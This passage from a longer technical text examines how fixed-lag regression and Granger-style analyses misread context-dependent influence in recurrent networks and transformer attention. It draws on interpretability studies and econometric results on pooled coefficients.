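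Unlike an LSTM's forget gate, Mamba's decay factor does not depend on the layer's own previous state. For fixed inputs, the recurrence is linear in the state, with coefficients that change from token to token. However, each token's vector already contains context from the layers below, so the same word can cause fast decay in one sentence and slow decay in another.

### What lag selection does with mixed decay rates

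Fixed-lag models struggle with variable decay even when each context on its own is simple. Suppose a cell's forget gate is 0.5 throughout half of the recorded sequences and 0.99 throughout the other half. Average survival at lag 10 is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.5^{10} + 0.99^{10}) \approx \tfrac12\,(0.001 + 0.904) \approx 0.45 .$$

The average gate value is 0.745, so a one-lag model with this retention would predict a survival of $0.745^{10} \approx 0.05$ at lag 10. This underestimates the average survival by a factor of almost nine. Neither the prediction nor the true average describes any actual sequence, because almost nothing survives in half of the sequences and almost everything survives in the other half.

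The discrepancy arises because each gate value persists across steps. If the gate instead switched between 0.5 and 0.99 at random, independently at every step, average survival would be exactly $0.745^{10}$, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages.

Analysts usually choose the number of lags with an information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra coefficients. For a single series with $n$ steps, $p$ lags and residual variance $\hat\sigma_p^2$, the two common ones are

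$$\text{AIC} = n \ln \hat\sigma_p^2 + 2p, \qquad \text{BIC} = n \ln \hat\sigma_p^2 + p \ln n ,$$

and the analyst picks the $p$ with the lowest score. In the mixed example, assume that what the cell writes is unpredictable and that both kinds of sequence have the same variance (otherwise the high-variance kind dominates the pooled fit). The pooled autocorrelation at lag $k$ is then $(0.5^k + 0.99^k)/2$, and the best linear predictor follows from it. As a fraction of the total variance, the residual is 0.445 with one lag, 0.423 with five and 0.411 with fifteen, and it approaches 0.408. Each extra lag helps a little, so the criteria keep asking for more as the data grow. Ignoring sampling noise, they choose approximately these numbers of lags:

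| Recorded steps | BIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 28 | 39 |

The correct number of lags is one in every sequence. Fitting a separate one-lag model to each kind of sequence leaves an average residual of 0.385, lower than the pooled model can reach with any number of lags. The pooled model's coefficients at long lags are also easy to misread as direct influences from the distant past, but the cell depends only on its previous value and on what it writes.

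With many units, the criteria may instead lead to too few lags. Each extra lag in a VAR adds $N^2$ coefficients, so minimizing BIC may select a model with only one or two lags, which misses the slow contexts.

### Long memory or changing regimes?

Econometricians have long known a version of this problem. A series has long memory if its autocorrelation falls off as a power of the lag, $k^{2d-1}$ with $d$ between 0 and 0.5, instead of geometrically. A mixture of two decay rates only imitates this over a limited range of lags, because the slower rate eventually takes over. But a continuous spread of rates can produce a true power law. If the gate is constant within each sequence and its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across sequences, average survival is

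$$\int_0^1 f^k\, df = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If more of the gates are close to 1, average survival falls even more slowly, and the pooled data can have long memory in the strict sense.

According to the review *Fractional integration and cointegration* (2022), Diebold and Inoue showed in 2001 that models that switch between regimes at random can also display typical long-memory behavior. The review adds that structural change and long memory are two labels for the same phenomenon in the settings they studied, so it makes little sense to call one of them spurious. *Asymptotics for Duration-Driven Long Range Dependent Processes* (2007) takes a similar view of models in which the lengths of the regimes generate the long memory.

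Long memory can also be mistaken for breaks. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026), a paper on forecasting energy demand, considers a long-memory series of length $n$ with no breaks. Adding one false break lowers the sum of squared residuals by an amount of order $n^{2d}$, while the BIC penalty grows only as $\ln n$. With enough data, BIC therefore selects regimes that do not exist. The paper concludes that breaks and memory have to be estimated together.

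Estimating memory separately within each regime can test whether long memory came from pooling the regimes. If it did, the separate estimates should drop sharply. *Semiparametric Estimation of Fractional Integration* (2025) divides an economic series into regimes around the oil shocks. Its preferred estimate stayed near 0.4 within the regimes, which suggests that the memory was genuine. But such estimates can depend heavily on the method. For the period before the oil shocks, another estimator gave only 0.07 when it used few frequencies, and moderate persistence when it used more. The question is easier to settle for an LSTM, because its forget gates can be read directly.

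### Aligning the series first

The smallest change to a fixed-lag model is to give each pair of series its own lag. In *Time series causal discovery with variable lags*, Petrungaro and Constantinou (2026) search for one dominant lag per pair, using a BIC-type score with an extra penalty on long lags. With 46 series of UK COVID-19 data and up to six lags, this cuts the possible predictors of each target from 276 to 46. Of the links they found, 46.8% had a lag longer than one day. But each pair's lag stays fixed over time, so the method cannot represent a gate that changes the lag. They also note that a single lag is only an approximation when an effect is spread over several lags.

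Amornbunchornvej, Zheleva and Berger-Wolf (2020), in *Variable-lag Granger Causality and Transfer Entropy for Time Series Analysis*, let the lag change from step to step. Their method first applies dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one series to match another as closely as possible. This pairs each target value $Y(t)$ with a source value $X(t-\Delta_t)$. The method then keeps either that source value or the one at the best constant lag, whichever is closer to $Y(t)$. Finally, it checks whether a regression using the realigned source predicts the target sufficiently better than the target's own past does.

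In one simulation used to test variable-lag methods, the target copied the source with a 5-step delay but froze from step 110 to step 170, much like a cell with its forget gate at 1 and its input gate at 0. The variable-lag methods outperformed their fixed-lag versions and also detected that trained fish were leading a shoal, which ordinary Granger causality missed.

A later benchmark, in *Multi-Band Variable-Lag Granger Causality* (Sookkongwaree, Lakmuang and Amornbunchornvej, 2025), gives more mixed results. It tested both methods on 30 simulated pairs for each kind of lag. When the lag switched between 12, 16 and 20 steps, the variable-lag method detected 60% of the links and the fixed-lag method 23%. When the lag was constant, the variable-lag method detected 73% and the fixed-lag method detected all of them. When different frequencies had different lags, both did badly, with the variable-lag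 method detecting 17% and the fixed-lag method 27%. An inventor of the variable-lag method co-wrote the benchmark, which makes the results unfavorable to that method more credible.

For neural networks, the assumptions are a bigger problem than these scores. The alignment is based on similarity, so the target has to resemble a delayed copy of the source. A cell that stores a value may resemble its source in this way, but unit 1150 in the LSTM affects other units through their gates, and its activity looks nothing like theirs. The definition allows other similarity measures, but the analyst would have to know in advance what kind of resemblance to look for.

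The alignment also cannot cross itself, so if one source value comes before another, its match cannot come after the other's match. Dependencies in language routinely break this rule. In "the boys that the man sees greet the guy", the first noun, "boys", determines the form of the second verb, "greet", and "man" determines the form of "sees".

The method also uses $Y(t)$ to choose the lag, then uses the source value at that lag to predict $Y(t)$. This is no longer prediction from the past, and it gives even unrelated series some correlation. A strict threshold can compensate. In the benchmark, the variable-lag method reported no links among 120 pairs of pure noise. But a strict threshold also makes the method less sensitive. In a test with several causes at once, Amornbunchornvej and colleagues had to lower the required improvement from 0.3 to 0.01 to raise accuracy from 23% to 93%. And because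 the lag is known only after the target's value, the method cannot be used to predict the delay in a new sentence.

### One constant decay per feature

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* goes back to constant decay, but learns a separate rate for each feature of a language model. A standard sparse autoencoder, the network that extracts the features, treats each token separately. This version gives feature $j$ a state that carries over:

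$$h_{j,t} = \lambda_j\, h_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_{j,t} ,$$

where $a_{j,t}$ is the feature's activation at the current token and $\lambda_j$ is a constant that the autoencoder learns while it reconstructs the model's activations from these states.

Reconstruction was about as good as with standard sparse autoencoders. In the small language model Pythia-160M, the learned rate $\lambda_j$ had a median of about 0.13 and a 95th percentile of 0.44. Features with low values tended to respond to particular strings, such as a piece of code, and features with high values to broad topics. In Gemma-2-2B, the slowest 1% of features identified the subject of a text with a score of 0.80 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.56 for a random 1%.

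The decay rates are surprisingly fast, however. A $\lambda_j$ of 0.44 means a half-life of less than one token, and even a Gemma feature for cosmology with a $\lambda_j$ of 0.918 has a half-life of only 8 tokens. Yet the same study found that after a standard feature activates, the model's activations stay tilted in its direction for at least 512 tokens. For most features, this persistence must therefore come largely from the feature activating repeatedly while the topic lasts. The paper suggests that repeated activation and slow decay both contribute. The persistence followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.32, as one might expect from a mixture of decay rates, but the fit alone cannot show whether the mixture is across features, across contexts or neither.

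The paper argues that the state still adapts to context even though each $\lambda_j$ is fixed after training. When the topic changes, the old features stop receiving activations and decay, while features for the new topic take over. In a text spliced from four subjects, the similarity between states of slow features was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the same features' activations, without the carried-over state, the difference was only 0.03.

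This is a fair reply for tracking topics, but it does not make the delay depend on the input. Only $a_{j,t}$, the new material, changes with context. The old material fades at the same rate whatever the next token is, so a feature of this kind could not store the fact that a subject is plural until the verb arrives, however far away, and then drop it at once.

A single constant may also hide the contexts in which a feature persists. When all 16,384 features in the study shared one coefficient, it settled at 0.04, and the slow features showed up only when each feature had its own. The same could happen within one feature that has to persist in some contexts and vanish in others, but the study did not test coefficients that vary by context.

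## Attention retrieves by content, not by distance

A recurrent network can use information about an earlier token only if that information survives every step in between. A transformer instead keeps a vector for every earlier token, and its attention layers use those vectors directly, whether the token is one position back or 10,000. The lag of an influence therefore depends on which earlier token the layer attends to, which often depends on what the tokens are.

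### One head as a lagged model

An attention layer contains several heads, which all have the same form and work in parallel. Let $x_s$ be the vector that enters the layer at position $s$. Each head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_s = W_Q x_s, \qquad k_s = W_K x_s, \qquad v_s = W_V x_s .$$

For its output at position $t$, the head compares the query at $t$ with the key at every position up to $t$. The score of position $s$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of these vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

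$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_r/\sqrt d)}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{t,s}\,v_s .$$

Three positions with scores of 3, 0 and 0 get weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. If a different token at $t$ changes the scores to 0, 0 and 3, the weight of 0.91 moves from the first position to the third.

Counting backward from $t$ gives

$$o_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \alpha_{t,t-k}\, W_V\, x_{t-k} .$$

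This has the form of a VAR with the coefficient matrix $\alpha_{t,t-k} W_V$ at lag $k$. Training fixes $W_V$, but the head recomputes the attention weights at every token. Lu and Yang (2025), in *Linear Transformers as VAR Models*, show that a single layer of linear attention, a variant without the softmax, is a VAR whose coefficients change at every step. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, treats the whole transformer as a special case of a nonlinear VAR with time-varying coefficients.

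With several layers, an influence can also travel through intermediate positions. If $l$ linear attention layers follow one another directly, Lu and Yang's formula gives $\binom{k+l-1}{l-1}$ paths between two positions $k$ steps apart. For three layers and a distance of 10, there are 66 paths, each with its own product of changing weights.

The Jacobian shows what modulates these influences. For an earlier position $s<t$, and leaving aside how the model encodes position,

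$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial x_s} = \alpha_{t,s}\Big[\,W_V + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\,(v_s-o_t)\,q_t^\top W_K\Big].$$

The $W_V$ term is the effect of changing what the head copies from $s$. The other term is the effect of changing how much it copies, like the terms that run through the gates of an LSTM. The current token's query affects both terms, so the current token modulates the influence of every earlier token. Earlier tokens also modulate each other's influence, because they share a fixed total attention weight.

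### Fixed distances and matching content

Many current language models encode position by rotation (rotary position embedding, or RoPE). They split each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. Up to a constant factor, the score is then

$$\sum_{l} A_l \cos\big(\theta_l\,(t-s)+\varphi_l\big),$$

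where $\theta_l$ is the speed of pair $l$, and $A_l$ and $\varphi_l$ depend on the contents of the query and the key. Both content and distance can therefore affect the score.

In some heads, attention depends only on distance. The best-known example is the previous-token head, which always attends one position back. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports heads whose queries all point in nearly the same direction, as do their keys, so $A_l$ and $\varphi_l$ hardly vary from token to token. In Qwen2.5-7B, some of these heads concentrate on lag 0, 1 or 2 and others on a lag above 500. The pattern persisted with prompts of random tokens. A fixed-lag model has the right form for such a head, provided it includes the right lag.

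An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", it attends to "Sally", however far back that is. The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information about "Aunt" to the vector at "Sally", so that the query from the second "Aunt" can match it. The previous-token head has a constant lag of 1, but the lag of the whole mechanism varies with the distance between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

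Retrieval heads copy the relevant part of a distant passage when a question requires it. They rely mainly on the coordinate pairs that rotate slowly, whose contribution to the attention score hardly changes with distance. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) zeroed the 32 slowest of 128 coordinates in these heads, and the model's recall of hidden facts fell from 100% to 18%. Zeroing 32 random coordinates left recall at 98%.

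A more direct test changes the distance and leaves the content alone. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, rotated the stored keys of all distant tokens so that they appeared to occupy a single position. Mistral-7B still found every code hidden in the text. At long range, though, the match has to be quite literal. When a question described an item without using its name, the models answered correctly at least nine times in ten if the item was a thousand tokens back, but almost never if it was 32,000 or 128,000 tokens back. Questions that used the exact word often still worked at those longer distances.

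In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define the contrast by what happens to a head's attention scores when the earlier vectors in an input trade places. The head acts positionally if the scores stay in place, and symbolically if they move with the vectors. They proved that a head can do both on the same input only if it spreads its attention evenly. They then gave Gemma-2-2B a list of 256 people and their favorite colors, swapped blocks of the list, and checked whether the attention stayed or moved. Early layers were more positional and late layers more symbolic. The balance also changed with the question, so a head's type is not entirely fixed. Symbolic behavior dominated when the question concerned the start of the list, and positional behavior gained as the target moved toward the end.

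### Counting the heads

Bayram counted retrieval heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models read text from old books with an inserted sentence containing a random five-character passphrase, and were then asked for the passphrase. The texts ran from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, with the sentence 10% to 90% of the way through, so its distance from the question ranged from roughly 100 to 7,400 tokens. A head counted as a retrieval head if its largest attention weight fell on the inserted sentence more than 10% of the time.

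| Model | Heads | Retrieval heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,024 | 42 | 4.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 47 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 59 | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,024 | 87 | 8.5% |

Switching off these 87 heads in OLMo-2 cut accuracy from 100% to zero, whereas switching off 87 random heads had no effect. The list of heads is less certain. Bayram also tried a stricter detection method, and only 22% of the heads that either method selected in Qwen2.5-7B were selected by both. The number of these heads seems to depend little on their width, since *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports similar numbers in models with fewer, wider heads.

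Oskin's census covered all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B as the model processed 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each from four novels. About 60% of attention went to "sinks", such as the marker at the start of the text, which absorb a head's attention when the head has nothing to contribute. Of the rest, just over half went to the current token and the 64 before it, 18.4% to content words farther back, and 17.3% to distant function words and punctuation, which carried almost no useful information.

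The largest share of remaining attention went to distant content in 490 heads, to the previous token in 214, to the band from 17 to 64 tokens back in 208, and to the current token in 69. The census classifies attention mostly by where it went, and a head can pick a nearby token for its content, so these counts don't show that 48% of heads are content-driven. Most heads also divide their attention widely. The median head gave its top category only 23%, and Oskin rated 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse.

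Another of Oskin's measurements separates content from distance better, because it compares tokens at similar distances. If the current token had occurred before, the token after that earlier occurrence received 1.7 times the usual attention for its distance. If the last two tokens had occurred together before, the token after that earlier pair received 3.8 times the usual attention.

Fixed-lag heads also tend to be purer than matching heads. In a small model that *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined, the three best previous-token heads scored 0.95 to 0.97, while the five best induction heads scored 0.19 to 0.25. A VAR fitted to such a model may therefore detect the previous-token links easily and appear to capture most of what attention does.

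The instruction can modulate a passage's influence even when the passage and its distance stay the same. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B identical passages with different instructions. One task required the model to identify and use the passage's language, and another made no use of the language. Mazaheri then copied in activations from a run on a passage in another language and measured how far this raised that language's rank in a readout at the answer position. On a logarithmic scale, the effect of the attention output at layer 39 was 16.5 times as large when the task required the language. On a percentile scale, which compresses differences near the top, layer 39 no longer clearly stood out from earlier layers.

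### Copying from a random distance

Oskin also followed 16 heads that copy from earlier occurrences of the current word. When they beat a simple text-matching rule, the median distance was 72 tokens in one half of the test, but a tenth of the distances were 13 or less and another tenth were 695 or more.

Let a source $x$ produce an independent value with mean 0 and variance 1 at every step. At each step the head copies one of the last 50 values into the target, so

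$$y_t = x_{t-D_t},$$

where $D_t$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 50 and does not depend on the values. Anyone who knows the distance can predict the target perfectly.

If we fit a linear model with 50 lags, the coefficient at lag $k$ is the covariance between $y_t$ and $x_{t-k}$, because the source values are uncorrelated with one another. This covariance is 1 when $D_t = k$ and 0 otherwise, which averages to $1/50 = 0.02$. Every lag therefore gets the same coefficient, and the prediction is the mean of the last 50 values. Its variance is $50 \times 0.02^2 = 0.02$, so the model explains 2% of the variance of a target that the source determines completely.

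A more flexible function of the source's past would not improve the prediction, because the mean of the last 50 values already minimizes the expected squared error. The missing information is the distance, which in a real head depends on the queries and keys. Transfer entropy, by contrast, is infinite in principle, because the source's past narrows the target from a continuous range to 50 exact values, but estimating it with 50 past values as inputs is hardly practical.

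Lag selection makes the problem worse. Each lag reduces the residual variance by only 0.04% of the total, too little to offset the BIC penalty unless the recording is long. Without sampling noise, BIC would select no lags in recordings shorter than about 25,000 steps and all 50 in longer ones. An analyst who trusts BIC would therefore conclude from a shorter recording that the source has no influence.

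More generally, if the head copies from lag $k$ with probability $p_k$, the linear model's coefficient for that lag is $p_k$, and the model explains a share $\sum_k p_k^2$ of the variance. Suppose a head copies from the previous token 80% of the time and otherwise from a random distance between 2 and 101. The model explains 64% of the variance, almost all of it through lag 1. Copying from the random distances happens on one step in five but accounts for only 0.04% of the variance, spread over 100 coefficients of 0.002 each, so an analyst would probably report a previous-token head with some noise.

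### Holding the attention pattern fixed

Anyone who has the model's weights can avoid this averaging by running the model on one prompt, recording the attention weights and treating them as constants. For the copying head, this gives a coefficient of 1 at the correct lag and 0 elsewhere.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built Anthropic's attribution graphs on this idea. Attention is not the only nonlinear part of a transformer. Each block also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every position separately, and normalization steps that rescale the vectors. The researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a transcoder, which consists of features that are mostly inactive and often interpretable. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention weights and the normalization factors, then add error terms so that the substitute reproduces the model's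 activations exactly. The input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. The contribution of feature $j$ to feature $i$ is

$$A_{j\to i} = a_j\, w_{j\to i},$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of $j$ and $w_{j\to i}$ adds up all the linear paths between the two, including those through attention heads.

In one case, a small 18-layer model was given the name "National Digital Analytics Group" (an invented organization) and the first letter of its acronym, "N", and had to complete the rest. The graph showed three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer "DAG". Building the graph did not require specifying a maximum lag or estimating coefficients from many samples. When the researchers changed feature activations to test their graphs, the effects mostly matched the predictions a few layers later, but much less so many layers later.

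Freezing attention keeps the $\alpha_{t,s}W_V$ term of the derivative above and drops the other. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, give a rough indication of how much can be learned from the attention weights alone. For each token in a document, they averaged the attention it received, weighted by the size of what each head copied from it, and compared this with the token's total effect on the outputs, computed from the model's full Jacobian. Over 85 documents, the average rank correlation in a small Qwen model was 0.635, compared with 0.02 when attention and Jacobian came from different documents. This supports using attention to see which tokens matter overall, but it does not validate individual links.

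Dropping this term is a serious loss when the question is why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and breaks off at a second "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". The graph contained a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but did not show why the model had picked that word. The researchers also asked in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the label of the correct option but left out the step in which the model recognized 1945 as correct. The researchers write that this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless" in cases like these.

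### Tracing the pattern's own causes

A follow-up by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, adds the missing part. Before the softmax, a score is a product of two vectors, one from the query position and one from the key position. If each vector is a sum of features $f_i$ or $g_j$ with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$, the score splits into pairs:

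$$q_t^\top k_s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_j .$$

Each pair shows how much one feature at the current token and one at the earlier token jointly raise or lower the score. The method also records which heads carry each link in the graph.

In the "Aunt Sally" case, the important heads responded to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped copying and predicted generic aunts' names instead. The heads that had earlier carried "Aunt" one position forward to "Sally" also depended on content, since their scores came mainly from a match between "first name" features at "Sally" and "title before a name" features at "Aunt". A VAR would record an ordinary lag-1 link, although the link appears to depend on the type of word.

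In the multiple-choice case, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's answer. Error terms partly obscured how the model computed the feature.

The method explains scores better than weights, because a position's weight also depends on the scores of all competing positions, and finding the important competitors still takes manual work. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position out of their analysis, so they could not explain, for example, how a head chooses the most recent of several matching names. The number of feature pairs also grows quickly. With 100 active features at each of two positions, a single score involves 10,000 pairs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents another method, ACC++, which identifies a few directions in the activations that cause a head to attend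 from one token to another. It needs only one run of the model and works without replacing the MLPs.

### An exact linear map for one input

Freezing can go further and cover the whole model without a transcoder. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the attention weights, the normalization factors and the nonlinear factor inside each MLP activation. Because the models he chose have no constant terms in their linear layers, everything that remains is a product of matrices. The predicted output vector is then

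$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^{+}(x^*)\, x_i^* ,$$

with one matrix $J_i^{+}$ for each input token. The relative error was about $10^{-6}$, essentially rounding error, and the method worked on several families of models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

Reproducing the output exactly at one input proves little by itself, since some matrix can turn any nonzero vector into any other. In Llama 3.2 3B, each token has its own matrix of $3{,}072 \times 3{,}072$ numbers, far more than the 3,072 outputs it reproduces. These matrices are informative because they come from the model's own weights. Golden found that a few directions account for most of each matrix, and that many of these directions correspond to relevant words. For a prompt about a bridge out of Marin, a county next to San Francisco, some of the words were related to the Golden Gate Bridge.

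However, these matrices are not the Jacobian and do not measure sensitivity, even though the title calls the models "locally linear". For example, the activation function $x\,\sigma(x)$ equals 1.76 at $x=2$. Freezing the factor $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ gives a coefficient that reproduces this value exactly. But if $x$ rises to 2.1, the frozen coefficient gives an increase of 0.088, while the true increase is 0.109. Golden notes that the map holds only at the exact input for which it was computed, so every new sequence needs new matrices.

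## What a single set of coefficients returns when influence varies

Each of Golden's matrices applies to a single input. A fixed-lag model is instead a pooled fit, with one set of coefficients for all the contexts in the recording. These coefficients still converge as the recording grows, and one can calculate their limits from what the network does in each context.

### The large-sample formula

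Divide the recorded steps into regimes, meaning classes of steps in which influences stay approximately constant, and let regime $k$ make up a fraction $\pi_k$ of all steps. The vector $x_t$ holds every past value that the model uses to predict $y_t$, at every lag. In regime $k$ the network follows

$$y_t = A_k x_t + e_t ,$$

where the error $e_t$ has mean zero and no correlation with the predictors. Assume also that every predictor has mean zero within each regime, and write $\Gamma_k$ for the predictors' covariance matrix in regime $k$.

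Least squares chooses the one matrix $A$ that minimizes the squared error over all steps. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_t y_t x_t^\top = A \sum_t x_t x_t^\top .$$

Now divide both sides by the number of steps. In a long recording, regime $k$ contributes $\pi_k A_k \Gamma_k$ to the left side and $\pi_k \Gamma_k$ to the sum on the right, so the fitted matrix approaches

$$A^* = \Big(\sum_k \pi_k A_k \Gamma_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k \pi_k \Gamma_k\Big)^{-1} .$$

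For a single source with coefficient $a_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ in regime $k$, this becomes

$$a^* = \frac{\sum_k \pi_k \sigma_k^2\, a_k}{\sum_k \pi_k \sigma_k^2} .$$

A regime's weight is its frequency times the variance of the source during that regime. Regimes in which the source varies more therefore count for more than others of the same length. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) equivalently describe the fitted slope as an average of the ratios $y/x$ at the individual data points, with weights proportional to $x^2$. A step at which the source equals 2 counts four times as much as a step at which it equals 1.

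The formula returns $A_k$ exactly if $A_k$ is the same in every regime, even if the covariances differ. If instead $\Gamma_k$ is the same in every regime, the formula returns the plain time average of the $A_k$. This was the case for the head that copies from a random distance, where each distance is a separate regime.

The assumption about means also matters. Suppose a source never influences a target, but both have a mean of 1 in half the steps and −1 in the rest, with variance 1 around those means. Regressing the target on the source then gives a coefficient of 0.5, because both means change with the context. Subtracting each regime's mean removes this error, but the analyst has to know the regimes.

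The general theory of such fits comes from econometrics. White (1980), in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, treated the regression as an approximation to a function of unknown form. The coefficients of such a misspecified model describe the best linear approximation to the process, not the process itself. According to *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014), White's framework also covers observations from different distributions, which a recording that mixes regimes contains. White assumed independent observations, which steps of a time series are not, but the formula above requires only that the averages converge. White also derived standard errors that remain valid under misspecification. They measure the uncertainty about $A^*$, so a narrow error bar does not indicate how far $A^*$ lies from any of the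 $A_k$.

### Loud regimes count for more

Suppose a gate blocks a source in 80% of steps and passes it on with a coefficient of 1 in the other 20%. The source has variance 1 while the gate is shut and variance 4 while it is open. The pooled coefficient is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 1 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 4 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4} = \frac{0.8}{1.6} = 0.5 ,$$

although the time average of the influence is 0.2. If the source were instead quiet while the gate is open, with variance 0.25, the pooled coefficient would be only 0.06. The first pattern seems more likely in a trained network, since a gate that opens when the source has something to pass on will tend to be open when the source is loud. But this is a guess, and it could differ from gate to gate.

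Economists know the one-source formula from Joshua Angrist's 1998 result on regressions that estimate treatment effects. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) gives the version for continuous variables. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a treatment has an average effect of 0.140 on the small group that receives it and 0.214 on everyone else. The regression gives 0.150, close to the effect on the small group.

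### Opposite influences cancel

Now suppose the coefficient is +1 in half of the steps and −1 in the other half, with the same source variance in both. The two halves cancel, and the pooled coefficient is 0. A longer recording only makes the estimate of zero more precise. If the source has variance 2 in the negative half and 1 in the positive half, the pooled coefficient becomes −1/3, so the difference in variance alone determines its sign.

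The problem also affects methods other than least squares. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) points out that a nonlinear system and its best linear approximation have the same covariances and spectra for a given input, so no method that uses only these quantities can distinguish them. Transfer entropy uses more of the data and would detect the link in this example if the source is Gaussian, though a different kind of cancellation can affect it.

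Influences that change sign occur in trained networks, as the effect of "not" on the sentiment GRU showed. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how much cancellation matters in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They scored each connection between components at each token position by its estimated effect on the output. Then they ranked the connections twice, first by the sum of the absolute scores and then by a sum in which positive and negative scores from different positions could cancel within each example. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%. Lists made by the same method from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

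A second comparison showed that summing scores across positions also favors connections with small effects at many positions over those with a large effect at one or two. These scores measure effects on the output, not coefficients at fixed lags, so the percentages do not carry over to a VAR. The results still show that pooling over positions can hide important connections in a real language model.

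### Links that do not exist

With several sources, a pooled fit can also assign a nonzero coefficient to a source that never acts. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have variance 1 throughout. In half of the steps, only $x_1$ drives the target, with a coefficient of 1, and the two sources correlate at 0.8. In the other half, neither source drives the target, and the two are uncorrelated.

Over the whole recording, the two sources correlate at 0.4. The target's covariance is 0.5 with $x_1$ and 0.4 with $x_2$. The fit solves

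$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a_1 \\ a_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_1 = \frac{0.34}{0.84} \approx 0.40, \quad a_2 = \frac{0.20}{0.84} \approx 0.24 .$$

If the target depended only on $x_1$, with a constant coefficient of 0.5, its covariance with $x_2$ would be $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The actual covariance is twice that, because the sources move together in exactly the steps when $x_1$ acts. A fit with constant coefficients can match the higher covariance only if $x_2$ has a nonzero coefficient. With noise of variance 1 in the target, adding $x_2$ lowers the residual variance from 1.25 to 1.20, and a few hundred recorded steps are enough to make the link significant in an ordinary Granger test.

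If the correlation had been 0.8 throughout, the fit would have returned 0.5 and 0, the correct time averages. A false link of this kind arises only when the sources' correlations or relative variances change along with the influence. For example, if the correlation stayed at 0.8 but $x_1$ had variance 4 while it acts and 1 otherwise, the fit would give $x_2$ a coefficient of about −0.38. Increasing the amplitude of all sources by the same factor distorts the weights but creates no false links.

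Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2021) found the same effect in regressions with several treatments in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*. Each treatment's coefficient is an average of that treatment's own effects plus a weighted sum of the other treatments' effects, with weights that add up to zero. In the example above, the effect of $x_1$ enters the coefficient of $x_2$ with a weight of +0.238 in the first half and −0.238 in the second. These contributions would cancel if $x_1$ had the same effect in both halves.

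The bias can also be small in practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalyzed Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned students to small classes or to classes with a teaching aide. They found that the effects varied substantially but contamination was minimal, because the variation was largely unrelated to the weights. There is less reason to expect this in a neural network, where the same input sets the gates and shapes the correlations among the units.

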